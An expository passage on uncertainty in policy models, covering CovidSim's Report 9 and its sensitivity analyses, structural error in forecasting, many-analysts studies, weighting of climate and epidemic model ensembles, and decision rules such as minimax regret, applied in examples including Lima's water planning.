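The model contained an artificial population whose ages, households, schools and workplaces matched official data. Infectious people could infect others at home, at school, at work or in the wider community. The modellers assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 others on average, that an average of 6.5 days would pass between one infection and the next, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They also represented policies as numbers. For example, they assumed that social distancing by everyone would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75% and increase contacts at home by 25%.

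For Great Britain, the main projections were:

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times the supply |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times the emergency capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within emergency capacity |

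The range for suppression depends on how many intensive care cases the government would wait for before starting distancing and closures. For the United States, the model projected 2.2 million deaths without measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with mitigation. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, and that distancing would be needed at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

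The report's inputs imply a wide range around the 510,000 deaths. The range of 410,000 to 550,000 mentioned earlier comes from varying only the initial reproductive number, from 2.0 to 2.6. The report also gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4% for the fatality ratio. If deaths rise in proportion to that ratio, the range is about 227,000 to 793,000. Setting both inputs to their lowest values gives about 182,000 deaths, and setting both to their highest gives about 856,000. These extremes are unlikely, but they fall outside both of the ranges found by varying one input at a time.

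The case against mitigation depended much less on the inputs. Even if the model had overestimated peak demand for intensive care fourfold, mitigation would still have required twice the available beds. The modellers also reported that varying the reproductive number or the fatality ratio did little to change the relative effectiveness of the policies. An official could therefore have relied on the comparison while treating the death totals as rough.

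The policies interacted, so adding up their separate effects would not have predicted their combined effect. In one set of runs, closing schools and universities for three months, with no other measure, reduced total deaths by 2%. The mitigation package reduced them by 49%. With the closures added, the package reduced deaths by only 29%, which is about 100,000 more deaths than without them. The closures probably left fewer people immune when the measures ended, so the second wave was larger.

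### What the code check found

Imperial did not immediately publish the code. When a reworked version appeared, software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020).

Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then ran the reworked code independently. He co-founded Codecheck, a service that reruns the programs behind scientific studies. The certificate from CODECHECK (2020) is dated 29 May. Eglen's output files were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the same code. The numbers differed slightly from those in the published report, mostly by less than 5%. The University of Cambridge notes that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. His check showed that the code could reproduce the report's main findings, which is possible even with badly written code. It did not show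 that the inputs were right.

*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, a preprint by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, reports that the model would have forecast later events well if its users had assumed a higher initial reproductive number. Users could only have known which value to choose after the events, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, but it does suggest that one input caused much of the error. According to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, the Edinburgh team also found that none of the proposed mitigation strategies would have kept predicted deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccination programme.

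### Six thousand runs

In 2021, computational scientists in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a global sensitivity analysis of CovidSim. The program had 940 parameters, many of them irrelevant to the task, such as settings for vaccines that did not yet exist. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers selected 60 parameters to explore and kept the 19 that had the most effect. They gave each one a range based on data or expert opinion, and treated every value in the range as equally likely. They then ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios:

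| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reproductive number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases at which distancing starts and stops | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Variance explained by the 19 inputs acting alone | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Variance explained by the three most influential inputs acting alone | About 50% | About 67% |
| Relative spread of the output, divided by that of the inputs | 3.1 | 2.0 |

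*Report 9* had projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few gave five or six times as many. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but some runs with the same policies reached that number in less than 200. A minister who saw only the single run would not have known that deaths could rise that fast.

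The three most influential inputs were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before infected people isolated. The first mattered mainly at the start of the epidemic. The other two depend on how people behave and how well a policy works in practice, so much of the uncertainty would have remained even with better data on the virus. A government can also shorten the delay before isolation, for instance by testing people sooner.

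Epidemics magnify small differences in growth rate, so the fact that the model magnified uncertainty by up to 300% does not by itself indicate a defect in the program. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, as in the earlier example, raising that rate by a tenth produces 82% more cases after 30 days, since e^(0.02 × 30) ≈ 1.82. Any model that represents exponential growth correctly will magnify errors in the growth rate.

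Recorded British deaths were well above most of the runs in the stricter scenario. The looser scenario came closer, but its epidemic started too slowly. *Report 9* did not claim that its scenarios would match the coming months, and neither scenario exactly described what the government did. The researchers also kept the initial reproductive number fixed within each scenario, although the Edinburgh results suggest that it was one of the inputs they most needed to vary. Their ranges for deaths, though wide, were therefore too narrow. They did not analyse the forecast of 510,000 deaths, so their results do not give a range for it.

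### How often published analyses are faulty

Saltelli's team examined 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis, published between 2012 and 2017 in 19 fields. They found that 34% varied one input at a time and 41% used a global method. The other 25% either did not make the method clear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model, for which varying one input at a time would have been enough.

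The overall failure rate depends on how one counts the unclear cases. Saltelli and colleagues give 42% in their summary and "up to 65%" in their conclusion. If every model that might have been linear was linear, the figure is still over 20%. Other researchers are likely to copy the reviewed papers, so ordinary practice may be worse. On the other hand, several members of the team develop global methods, and a one-at-a-time analysis of a slightly nonlinear model can still rank the inputs correctly. The review shows that many analysts used a method that could mislead, but not how often it did.

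Global methods require more statistical training and computing time, which partly explains the problem. The team also suspects that some modellers dislike the results. When a cost-benefit analysis includes all the uncertainty, its result may range from a large loss to a large gain, and the client may not want to hear that.

Medical researchers often present their results as a tornado plot, a bar chart that shows the effect of changing each input by itself. An official who receives one should ask whether the modellers also varied the inputs together, and whether the preferred policy still ranked first when they did.

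### Whether more detail makes the answer less certain

Modellers often respond to doubts by adding detail. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, argue that this usually widens the range of answers when no data are available to test the model. They use "effective dimensions" to mean how many inputs noticeably affect the output and how many of them interact at once. They generated more than two million artificial models and found that the spread of outputs tended to grow with both.

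When a model multiplies uncertain inputs together, the relative uncertainty of the output grows with the number of inputs. If an output is the product of n independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the output's standard deviation is √(1.04ⁿ − 1) times its mean. That is 20% of the mean for one input, 47% for five and 69% for ten.

One practical example is a model of radioactive waste leaking from an underground store. It follows the material from the waste to a protective buffer, then through the rock and into drinking water. The number of influential inputs rises from one to two, five and then six over these stages, and uncertainty increases most between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people receive. Such a limit would be easier to check. But regulators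 would still need to estimate the dose to decide how much leakage is safe, so uncertainty about the dose would affect their choice of limit.

Basu and Andrews write that public health modellers often have to choose between a more realistic model and one based on more solid data. A complex model fits the data more easily, they add, but that does not necessarily make it more reliable. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, a 2020 preprint, likewise reports simulations in which added complexity did little to improve prediction.

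A wider range is not necessarily less accurate, however, because a narrow range may only reflect a factor the model leaves out. Omitting a factor in effect treats its influence as known. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) describes a conjecture by the ecologist Robert O'Neill that models that are too simple make systematic errors because they miss important features, while models that are too complex accumulate errors from their estimated parameters. The best model would then be somewhere in between, but nobody can calculate where without data to test against.

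Some decisions also require a detailed model. *Report 9* assumed that the virus would kill 0.03% of infected people in their twenties and 9.3% of those over 80. In its projections, adding distancing for over-70s to case isolation and household quarantine increased the reduction in deaths from 31% to 49%. A model without ages could not have assessed that policy, which justifies including age groups but not all 940 parameters.

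The Conversation's *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to useless scientific predictions*, an article on the work by Puy's team, places the burden of proof on those who believe that added detail makes estimates more accurate. That is reasonable for a modeller who wants to add another hundred parameters, but someone who proposes a simpler model should also have to show that what it omits would not change the choice of policy. Both are hard to prove with very large models, because a model that takes days to run cannot be run thousands of times.

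### What the indices depend on

The indices depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs as well as on the model. In the first example, X₁ and X₂ each explained 44% of the variance. If the analyst keeps the same equation but doubles the standard deviation of X₁ to 1, X₁ explains 67% and X₂ only 17%. The researchers who tested CovidSim let one household contact rate vary within 20% of its usual value, and acknowledged that they could equally have chosen 15%. Someone who wants to make an input look unimportant can give it a narrow range, which is one reason for sensitivity auditing.

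The standard indices also assume that the inputs are independent. Suppose case counts show that an epidemic is growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, while the average delay between infections could be anywhere from 4 to 6 days. Under the simplest formula, R = 1 + rT, the reproductive number R must then be between 1.8 and 2.2, and longer delays imply higher values. An analyst who samples R and the delay separately will sometimes combine an R of 2.2 with a delay of 4 days, or 1.8 with 6. Cases in those runs double every 2.3 or 5.2 days, compared with 3.5 in the data, so part of the resulting uncertainty comes from combinations that the case counts have already ruled out.

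Finally, varying the inputs leaves the equations unchanged, so it cannot reveal structural error, which no choice of parameters can remove. If CovidSim left out an important route of infection, all 6,000 runs left it out too. Analysts can partly address this by treating the choice of equation as another input, though this tests only the equations they include. Puy's team did so for a model of irrigation, which needs a formula for how much water evaporates from a reference crop such as grass. About 50 formulas exist, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When the team picked one of those two at random for each run, the estimates of water use became much more uncertain than with either formula alone.

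## Comparing models built in different ways

Puy's team could measure the effect of a doubtful equation because a popular alternative already existed, but often nobody knows what the right equation would be. Every policy model has structural errors, such as a straight line where the real relationship curves, and some philosophers argue that even a tiny error of this kind can ruin a forecast.

### A pond with slightly wrong equations

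Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, make this argument with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let u = r(1 − r), which is small when the pond is nearly empty or nearly full. A forecaster calculates each week's population from the last using the rule

next r = 4u

In the case they simulate, the true rule simplifies to

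next r = 3.92u + 0.32u²

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. But the forecaster's rule doubles small differences every week on average, so the error grows. If the pond starts 30% full, the rules give:

| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 34.7% |

Small errors in the starting conditions grow in the same way, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with it by running an ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting points, and treating the spread of results as probabilities. This works if the equations are right. Frigg and his co-authors ran both rules from 1,024 starting points close together. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then the forecaster was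 giving high probabilities to populations that would not occur. When they repeated the test with 2,048 randomly chosen ensembles, the forecaster's probabilities at eight weeks were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first test.

Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect, after a moth that is better camouflaged than a butterfly.

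Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were dangerous to bet on. Frigg and colleagues imagine that the forecaster opens a casino and uses the model to set the odds. If the model gives an event a 1% chance, a winning £1 bet pays £100. If the true chance is 5%, the casino loses £4 on average for every £1 staked. In their simulations, every casino that started with £1 million went bankrupt within 40 rounds, although the gamblers knew no more than the owner. In another simulation, the casino survived once the owner refused to pay more than five times the stake on any event. Insurers and governments are in a similar position when they use a model's probabilities to set premiums or policies.

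### Whether the pond is typical

The pond example shows that a small structural error can ruin a forecast, but not how often this happens. Frigg's group used the mathematics of structural stability to argue that it is common. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact, apart from slight distortion. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems are not structurally stable and have no structurally stable system close to them. Frigg's group concluded that anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model, in which effects are not proportional to causes, should first show that the model is structurally stable. They admitted that the step from Smale's theorem to bad probability forecasts was a plausibility argument, not a rigorous proof.

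The philosophers of science Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin challenged this conclusion in 2016. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg then examined the mathematics in detail in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They point out that structural instability means only that similar systems are not guaranteed to behave alike. One exception is enough to make a system unstable, even if nearly all similar systems give almost identical predictions. The solar system is structurally unstable in this sense, yet astronomers predict its movements extremely well. The definition also concerns the shape of a system's behaviour, so unlike the butterfly effect, it provides no measure of how large an error will become or how fast it will grow.

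Nabergall and colleagues also object to the pond example itself. The theorems that Frigg's group cites cover systems that can run backwards as well as forwards. The forecaster's rule cannot run backwards, because ponds that are 30% and 70% full both become 84% full a week later. It is also easy to find two rules that nearly agree for one week, because a modeller can add any term of limited size if it is multiplied by a small enough number. Some of these additions are bound to make the rules disagree later. Nobody has shown that climate scientists' mistakes resemble the one in the pond example. Nabergall and colleagues add that the extra term becomes large when r is below 0 or above 1, but this objection is weak because a pond cannot hold a negative number of fish.

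Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, but they restrict their own claim to structurally unstable models. The 2014 paper made the broader claim that the slightest structural error is enough to compromise a nonlinear model's predictions.

The critics are right that the theorems do not put the burden of proof on everyone who uses a nonlinear model. But the critics don't show that any particular forecast is safe, and Nabergall's team accepts that structural errors sometimes matter more than errors in the starting conditions. For instance, chemical reactions on clouds above the poles produce the ozone hole, and a model without those reactions would never produce one, whatever its starting conditions. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that both sides agree structural error can be a real problem and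 disagree mainly about how widespread the problem is. Lam recommends checking that the particular projection is stable enough for its purpose, without requiring the whole model to be stable.

How far to trust a climate projection depends largely on how detailed it is. Frigg's group was especially critical of UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that gave probabilities for quantities such as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. Nabergall's team also considers regional projections particularly difficult, although it blames coarse grids and poorly understood processes. On either view, an engineer has reason to distrust a precise probability for one city. Projections of global average warming are much less detailed, and those made since 1970 have a good record.

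### Many teams, one question

In October 2012, seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast, the European Centre's ensemble correctly predicted that it would strike near New York, while the American weather service's ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. Both agencies had varied their starting conditions, but neither ensemble included the other's model, so anyone who saw only one would have underestimated the uncertainty.

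Social scientists have measured this kind of disagreement by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported the results from 29 teams who had tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. Across all 29 teams, the analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of the analyses each explained little of the spread.

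In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams all had the same international survey data but reached quite different results. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that agreement was low regardless of the researchers' methodological expertise. It also describes an experiment in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

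The question itself may have caused some of the disagreement about immigration. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas as different as pensions and housing. Teams that chose different measures were testing different hypotheses, so their answers could differ without any being wrong. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, say that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. A ministry that commissions one study is often in this situation, and it never sees what other teams would have found.

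If vague questions were the whole problem, a precise question would solve it. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested this with 146 teams. Each team estimated how far an American programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, changed the chance that eligible immigrants worked full-time. The programme protects some people who arrived illegally as children from deportation and lets them work. The teams did the task three times, with less freedom each time:

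| What the organisers fixed | Range of the middle half of estimates | Range of the middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the source of data | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 people |
| Also the groups to compare | 4.0 points | 29,144 people |
| Also the cleaned data | 2.4 points | Almost none |

Specifying the comparison did not make the estimates more similar, mainly because some teams did not fully follow the instructions. The estimates were closest when everyone used the same cleaned data, which suggests that decisions such as whom to leave out of the sample had a large effect. This evidence is not conclusive, because the fall in variance was not statistically significant. Huntington-Klein and Portner found no effect of peer review or of the researchers' experience.

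A single study's margin of error leaves out this variation between teams. The middle half of the first set of estimates spanned 3.1 points, which would imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 points if the estimates followed a bell curve. Suppose one team reports a standard error of 1 point, which covers only chance variation in the sample. Adding the variation between teams gives √(1² + 2.3²) ≈ 2.5 points. The true figure would be higher, since some teams' estimates were far from the rest.

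These were statistical analyses, not simulations, but policy models take many of their fitted numbers from such analyses. The sugar tax example needed an estimate of how much purchases fall when prices rise, and another competent team might have produced a different estimate.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between models that differ this much seems reassuring. Levins thought modellers could not maximise generality, realism and precision together, and he relied on agreement between models to make up for their simplifications. Every model contains false assumptions, but if several models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any of those assumptions. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For instance, he used three models of evolution to argue that species in uncertain environments evolve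 to tolerate a wider range of conditions.

Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models supports their shared prediction only in special cases. If we know that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all predict must also be true. But if all of them are false, as Levins assumed, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence of anything outside the models, since they may agree because they share an assumption.

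Levins replied that models of the same process share a core, which biologists have separate reasons to believe, and that each model adds its own simplifications. Agreement between the models then shows that the result comes from the core. This is a good defence, but it means comparing models can't establish the core itself, which needs support from tested theory or from comparisons with what happened.

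For example, all four versions of the early epidemic growth model agreed that cases were rising, whatever delays they assumed, but they all took their growth rate from the same case counts. If those counts had risen only because hospitals were testing more people, all four versions would have been wrong, and so would a fifth based on the same counts.

The loss of information from shared errors can be calculated. Suppose that n models have errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent models:

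n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 20 models are worth | 100 models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between models, using five times as many adds almost nothing. Officials would therefore gain more from one model with a different origin than from several variants of the models they already have.

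Climate models from different centres have much in common. Some centres borrow code from others. Australian scientists, for example, built ACCESS-CM2 around the atmosphere component of the British HadGEM3 model. Even centres that write their own code read the same papers and adjust their models' parameters to the same observations. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 climate models and estimated that the 24 were equivalent to only about eight independent models.

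### The hot climate models

For the sixth Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), modelling centres around the world ran the same experiments. Many climate scientists then averaged the results, giving each model equal weight, a practice they call model democracy. Mark Zelinka and colleagues reported in 2020 that ten of the first 27 models had a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, mostly because of how they represented clouds. Weighting the 27 models equally would put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 10/27, or 37%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most 34% for all values outside that range.

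Thompson and Smith explain that such a vote has no clear meaning as a probability, because a probability needs a defined set of possibilities. For a parameter, this set is a range of numbers, but nobody knows how to list all the possible equations for the climate or how likely each one is. The models that exist are the ones that institutions had the money and reasons to build. HadGEM3 and ACCESS-CM2, for example, both have high sensitivities, and each got a vote even though they use largely the same atmosphere model.

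*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper, notes that the hot models included sophisticated physics, performed well on a range of tests, and seemed to their developers at least as good as earlier models. Scientists therefore needed a reason to discount them beyond their unexpected results.

Lukas Brunner and colleagues published one method in 2020. They weighted 33 models both for their match with observations and for their independence:

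weight of model i = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

Here Dᵢ measures how far the model is from the observations, including past warming, and Sᵢⱼ measures how far it is from another model j. The sum covers all the other models, and the two σ values set how strict each comparison is. An exact copy adds 1 to the denominator, so a model and its copy each get half the weight it would have had alone.

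A small example shows both effects. Suppose that model A projects 3°C of warming and models B and C both project 5°C, but C is a copy of B:

| Method | Weights of A, B and C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 4.3°C |
| Allowing for the copy | 1, ½, ½ | 4.0°C |
| Also halving B and C for matching observations less well | 1, ¼, ¼ | 3.7°C |

Brunner's team found that weighting the real models reduced the average projected warming from 4.1 to 3.7°C. These figures compare the end of this century with 1995–2014 in a scenario with very high emissions. The weights depend on choices about which observations to use and how strict to be, so someone who already expects a low figure could choose weights that produce one. Analysts can guard against this by setting the rules before they calculate the average.

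Hausfather and colleagues, who warned about these models in 2022, suggested a simpler rule. They would keep only models that project 1.4 to 2.2°C of warming by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1% a year. The Intergovernmental Panel had judged this range likely from several kinds of evidence. The rule is easy to apply, but it also removes outcomes that are unlikely but possible. A city planning a flood barrier may still want to see a hot model's projection, provided nobody presents it as the most likely outcome.

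A hot model can also be suitable for other purposes. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* reports that scientists gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. For example, someone who wants to know how heavily it would rain in a world 2°C warmer can look at the years in which a hot model reaches 2°C and ignore that it gets there too soon. This applies Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view to a whole group of models.

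### A procedure for consulting several models

A government that wants advice from several models can't simply collect whatever results exist, because their authors may have answered different questions. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, tried a more organised procedure in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Sixteen research groups used 17 models to compare rules for reopening non-essential workplaces in a typical American county of about 100,000 people. The work had four stages:

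1. *A common question.* The organisers gave every group the same data, four reopening rules and five outcomes to project from 15 May to 15 November 2020. The outcomes were infections, deaths, peak hospital demand, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days that workplaces were closed.
2. *Separate work.* Each group ran its own model and submitted a full range of probabilities for each outcome under each rule. The results were due on 15 June.
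3. *Discussion.* On 24 June the groups met with an independent facilitator. They saw all the results without names, so that nobody would defer to a well-known team.
4. *A second round.* The groups revised their models by 12 July, and the organisers combined the results and reported them five days later.

The discussion was worth the delay because it cleared up misunderstandings about the rules. The strictest rule kept workplaces shut for the whole 184-day period, but in the first round the groups reported very different numbers of days closed, partly because some had started counting from the first stay-at-home order. In the second round they all agreed. Another rule reopened workplaces once cases fell to 1% of their peak, but this never happened in several models, so the organisers changed the threshold to 5%. They wanted to remove misunderstandings but keep real disagreements about the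 disease, so they did not ask the groups to reach a consensus.

To combine the results, the organisers gave each group equal weight and averaged the probabilities. If one model gives a 10% chance that a hospital will run out of beds and another gives 50%, the combined chance is 30%. Averaging the predicted numbers of patients instead could give a figure below the hospital's capacity and hide the danger. The combined results were:

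| When workplaces reopen | Infections compared with immediate reopening | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the six months | 82% fewer | 184 |
| When cases fall to 5% of the peak | 66% fewer | 129 |
| Two weeks after the peak | 46% fewer | 96 |
| Immediately | – | 0 |

The models differed widely on the number of infections but mostly agreed on how to rank the rules. Shea and colleagues had not expected this, because nobody then knew much about the effects of closures. But Orzack and Sober's objection applies here. In almost any epidemic model, people catch the disease through contact, so longer closures reduce infections, and models that share this assumption will tend to rank the rules in the same order. The results for compromises were more informative, because none worked as well as Shea and colleagues had hoped. They had thought that reopening once cases fell to 5% of the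 peak might protect health almost as well as staying closed, but in the combined results it was clearly worse.

Combining the models also gave a better estimate of the risks. The typical peak in hospital demand was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But a county with 200 hospital beds had an 11% chance of running out if workplaces stayed closed and a 34% chance if they reopened. Most single models would have given too narrow a range of outcomes, since they tended to capture less than half of the combined uncertainty.

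The organisers later checked the projected deaths against 84 counties of about the right size that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. The median county reported 48 deaths, and the middle half reported between 27 and 71. The combined projection had a median of 73, with its middle half between 12 and 228. This is a reasonable match for an early projection, though many outcomes would have fallen within such a wide range. The check covered only the strictest rule, so it did not test the ranking of the rules.

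Equal weights made sense in this case because nobody had yet seen which models performed well. The Forecast Hub's combined forecasts of deaths also proved more reliable than most single models. With the hot climate models, by contrast, scientists had independent evidence against some of the results. Officials who consult the same groups repeatedly can start with equal weights and adjust them as outcomes come in. They should also ask each group at the start which data and code it shares with the others. Shea's team collected details of every model's structure and assumptions but found nothing that clearly explained why the projections differed. They also found no factor that would reverse the ranking; such a factor would have been a top priority for further research.

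The typical group spent about 64 hours on the procedure and one spent 1,000, mostly without funding. The whole exercise took about two months, which is too long for many decisions in an epidemic, but officials can act on the first round while the second is under way. Practice also makes the process faster. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which grew partly out of this project, completed 13 rounds in little more than a year and produced two sets of projections for the Omicron variant just over two weeks apart.

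## Going from model results to a policy choice

The models that Shea and colleagues combined projected fewer infections if workplaces stayed closed for six months than if they reopened once cases fell to 5% of the peak, but the six-month policy meant 55 more days of closure. No model can show whether the extra protection is worth those 55 days, because that depends on how people value health, income and freedom. A government must also choose a policy even when its models disagree and nobody knows which one is right.

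### A table of losses

Suppose a government must choose between three policies in an epidemic, and two versions of the earlier growth model fit the case counts equally well: model A, with exponential delays between infections, and model B, with fixed ones. Halving transmission would stop the growth only if A is right. Officials estimate the total harm from each policy under each model, counting deaths, illness and economic damage in the same units. (The figures are only for illustration.)

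| Policy | Loss if model A is right | Loss if model B is right |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 40 | 100 |
| Moderate measures | 20 | 60 |
| Strict measures | 35 | 40 |

Officials can reject "no measures" immediately, since both other policies do better whichever model is right. Choosing between those two is harder because strict measures cost 15 more than moderate ones if A is right, but 20 less if B is right.

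The usual approach is to minimise expected loss, which means multiplying each loss by the probability of the model and adding the results. If p is the probability that B is right, the expected losses are:

moderate measures: 20(1 − p) + 60p = 20 + 40p

strict measures: 35(1 − p) + 40p = 35 + 5p

The two expected losses are equal when p = 15/35 = 3/7, or about 43%. Moderate measures have the lower expected loss below that figure, and strict measures above it. Officials therefore don't need to know p exactly. If their advisers put it anywhere between 50% and 80%, strict measures have the lower expected loss throughout the range. If the advisers' range is 20% to 60%, expected loss alone doesn't determine which measures to choose.

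The table also shows the value of finding out which model is right. If p is 50%, strict measures have an expected loss of 37.5. Officials who learned the right model before choosing would pick the better policy in either case, and their average loss would be (20 + 40)/2 = 30. Collecting data on delays is therefore worth at most 7.5. If waiting for the data would do more harm than that, the government should act now.

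Choosing the policy with the lowest expected loss is easiest to defend when the probabilities come from a long record of forecasts and the decision is one of many, so that good and bad luck roughly balance. A hospital that plans its staffing every week from admissions forecasts is in this position, but a government facing a new virus usually isn't.

### When no probability is credible

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. A very cautious government could choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest, which here is strict measures, at 40. Economists call this rule maximin because they usually state it as maximising the minimum welfare.

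Another rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the best one available under the same model. The difference is the policy's regret, and the rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

| Policy | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Moderate measures | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Strict measures | 15 | 0 | 15 |

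Strict measures are again the choice, but the two rules can disagree. If strict measures had a loss of 45 under model A instead of 35, their worst loss would still be lower than that of moderate measures, but their largest regret, 25, would be higher, so minimax regret would select moderate measures.

The economist Charles Manski prefers minimax regret when nobody can give a credible probability. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) explains that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whichever model is right. He also shows that a government using this rule should often divide people between two treatments instead of giving everyone the same one. In the example, suppose strict measures apply in a share s of similar regions and moderate measures in the rest. The regret is 15s if A is right and 20(1 − s) if B is right. These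 are equal when s = 4/7, which gives a maximum regret of only about 8.6. The government could also compare the regions to learn which model is right. But this calculation assumes that what happens in one region doesn't affect another, which is reasonable for a heart drug and usually false for an infectious disease.

One drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option the rule would never select can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes relying on an untested drug, with a loss of 10 if model A is right and 150 if model B is right. The rule would never select the drug, because its largest regret is 110. But the lowest possible loss under model A is now 10, so the largest regret of strict measures rises to 25, while that of moderate measures stays at 20. The rule therefore switches from strict to moderate measures, although neither policy has changed.

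The answer can also change if someone adds a far-fetched model to the table, so officials have to judge, at least roughly, which models are probable enough to include. If every adviser thought model B had a 1% chance of being right, strict measures would have an expected loss of about 35 and moderate ones about 20, and the worst case would be a poor reason to choose the strict ones. Minimax regret is most defensible when officials have no good grounds for saying which side of 3/7 the probability is on. Maximin makes most sense when the worst loss is one a country could not recover from.

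### Water for Lima

A table like this is hard to use when there are hundreds of possible futures. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, starts with a plan rather than with probabilities. Analysts simulate the plan in many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that works acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would be better in the future that seems most likely.

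Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, applied this method and some related ones in Lima, the capital of Peru, a desert city of about 9.8 million people with 6 millimetres of rain a year. The city's water utility, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. It had based its plan for 2040 on recent trends in demand and on the past climate. The analysis had four steps:

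1. The analysts created 300 futures with different combinations of river flow and demand. Lima used about 855 million cubic metres of water a year, and SEDAPAL expected 1,125 million by 2040, but the highest demand they considered plausible was 1,800 million.
2. They simulated the water system in each future. They counted it as reliable if it met at least 90% of demand 90% of the time.
3. They looked for the best combination of projects for the full budget, three-quarters of it and half of it, both with and without three projects that would be difficult to build.
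4. They arranged the results in a decision tree showing what to build now, what to monitor and what to build later.

Ten projects costing $1.83 billion provided the same reliability as the best combination for the full budget, a saving of about 25%, or more than $600 million. Three of the projects, costing $794 million together, were in every combination the decision tree used, so SEDAPAL could start on them immediately. Two of the difficult projects were critical, because without them the system would be reliable only if demand stayed below SEDAPAL's forecast or river flows increased greatly. One reservoir and treatment plant made the supply less reliable in dry futures because it drew on the same river as a more effective plant.

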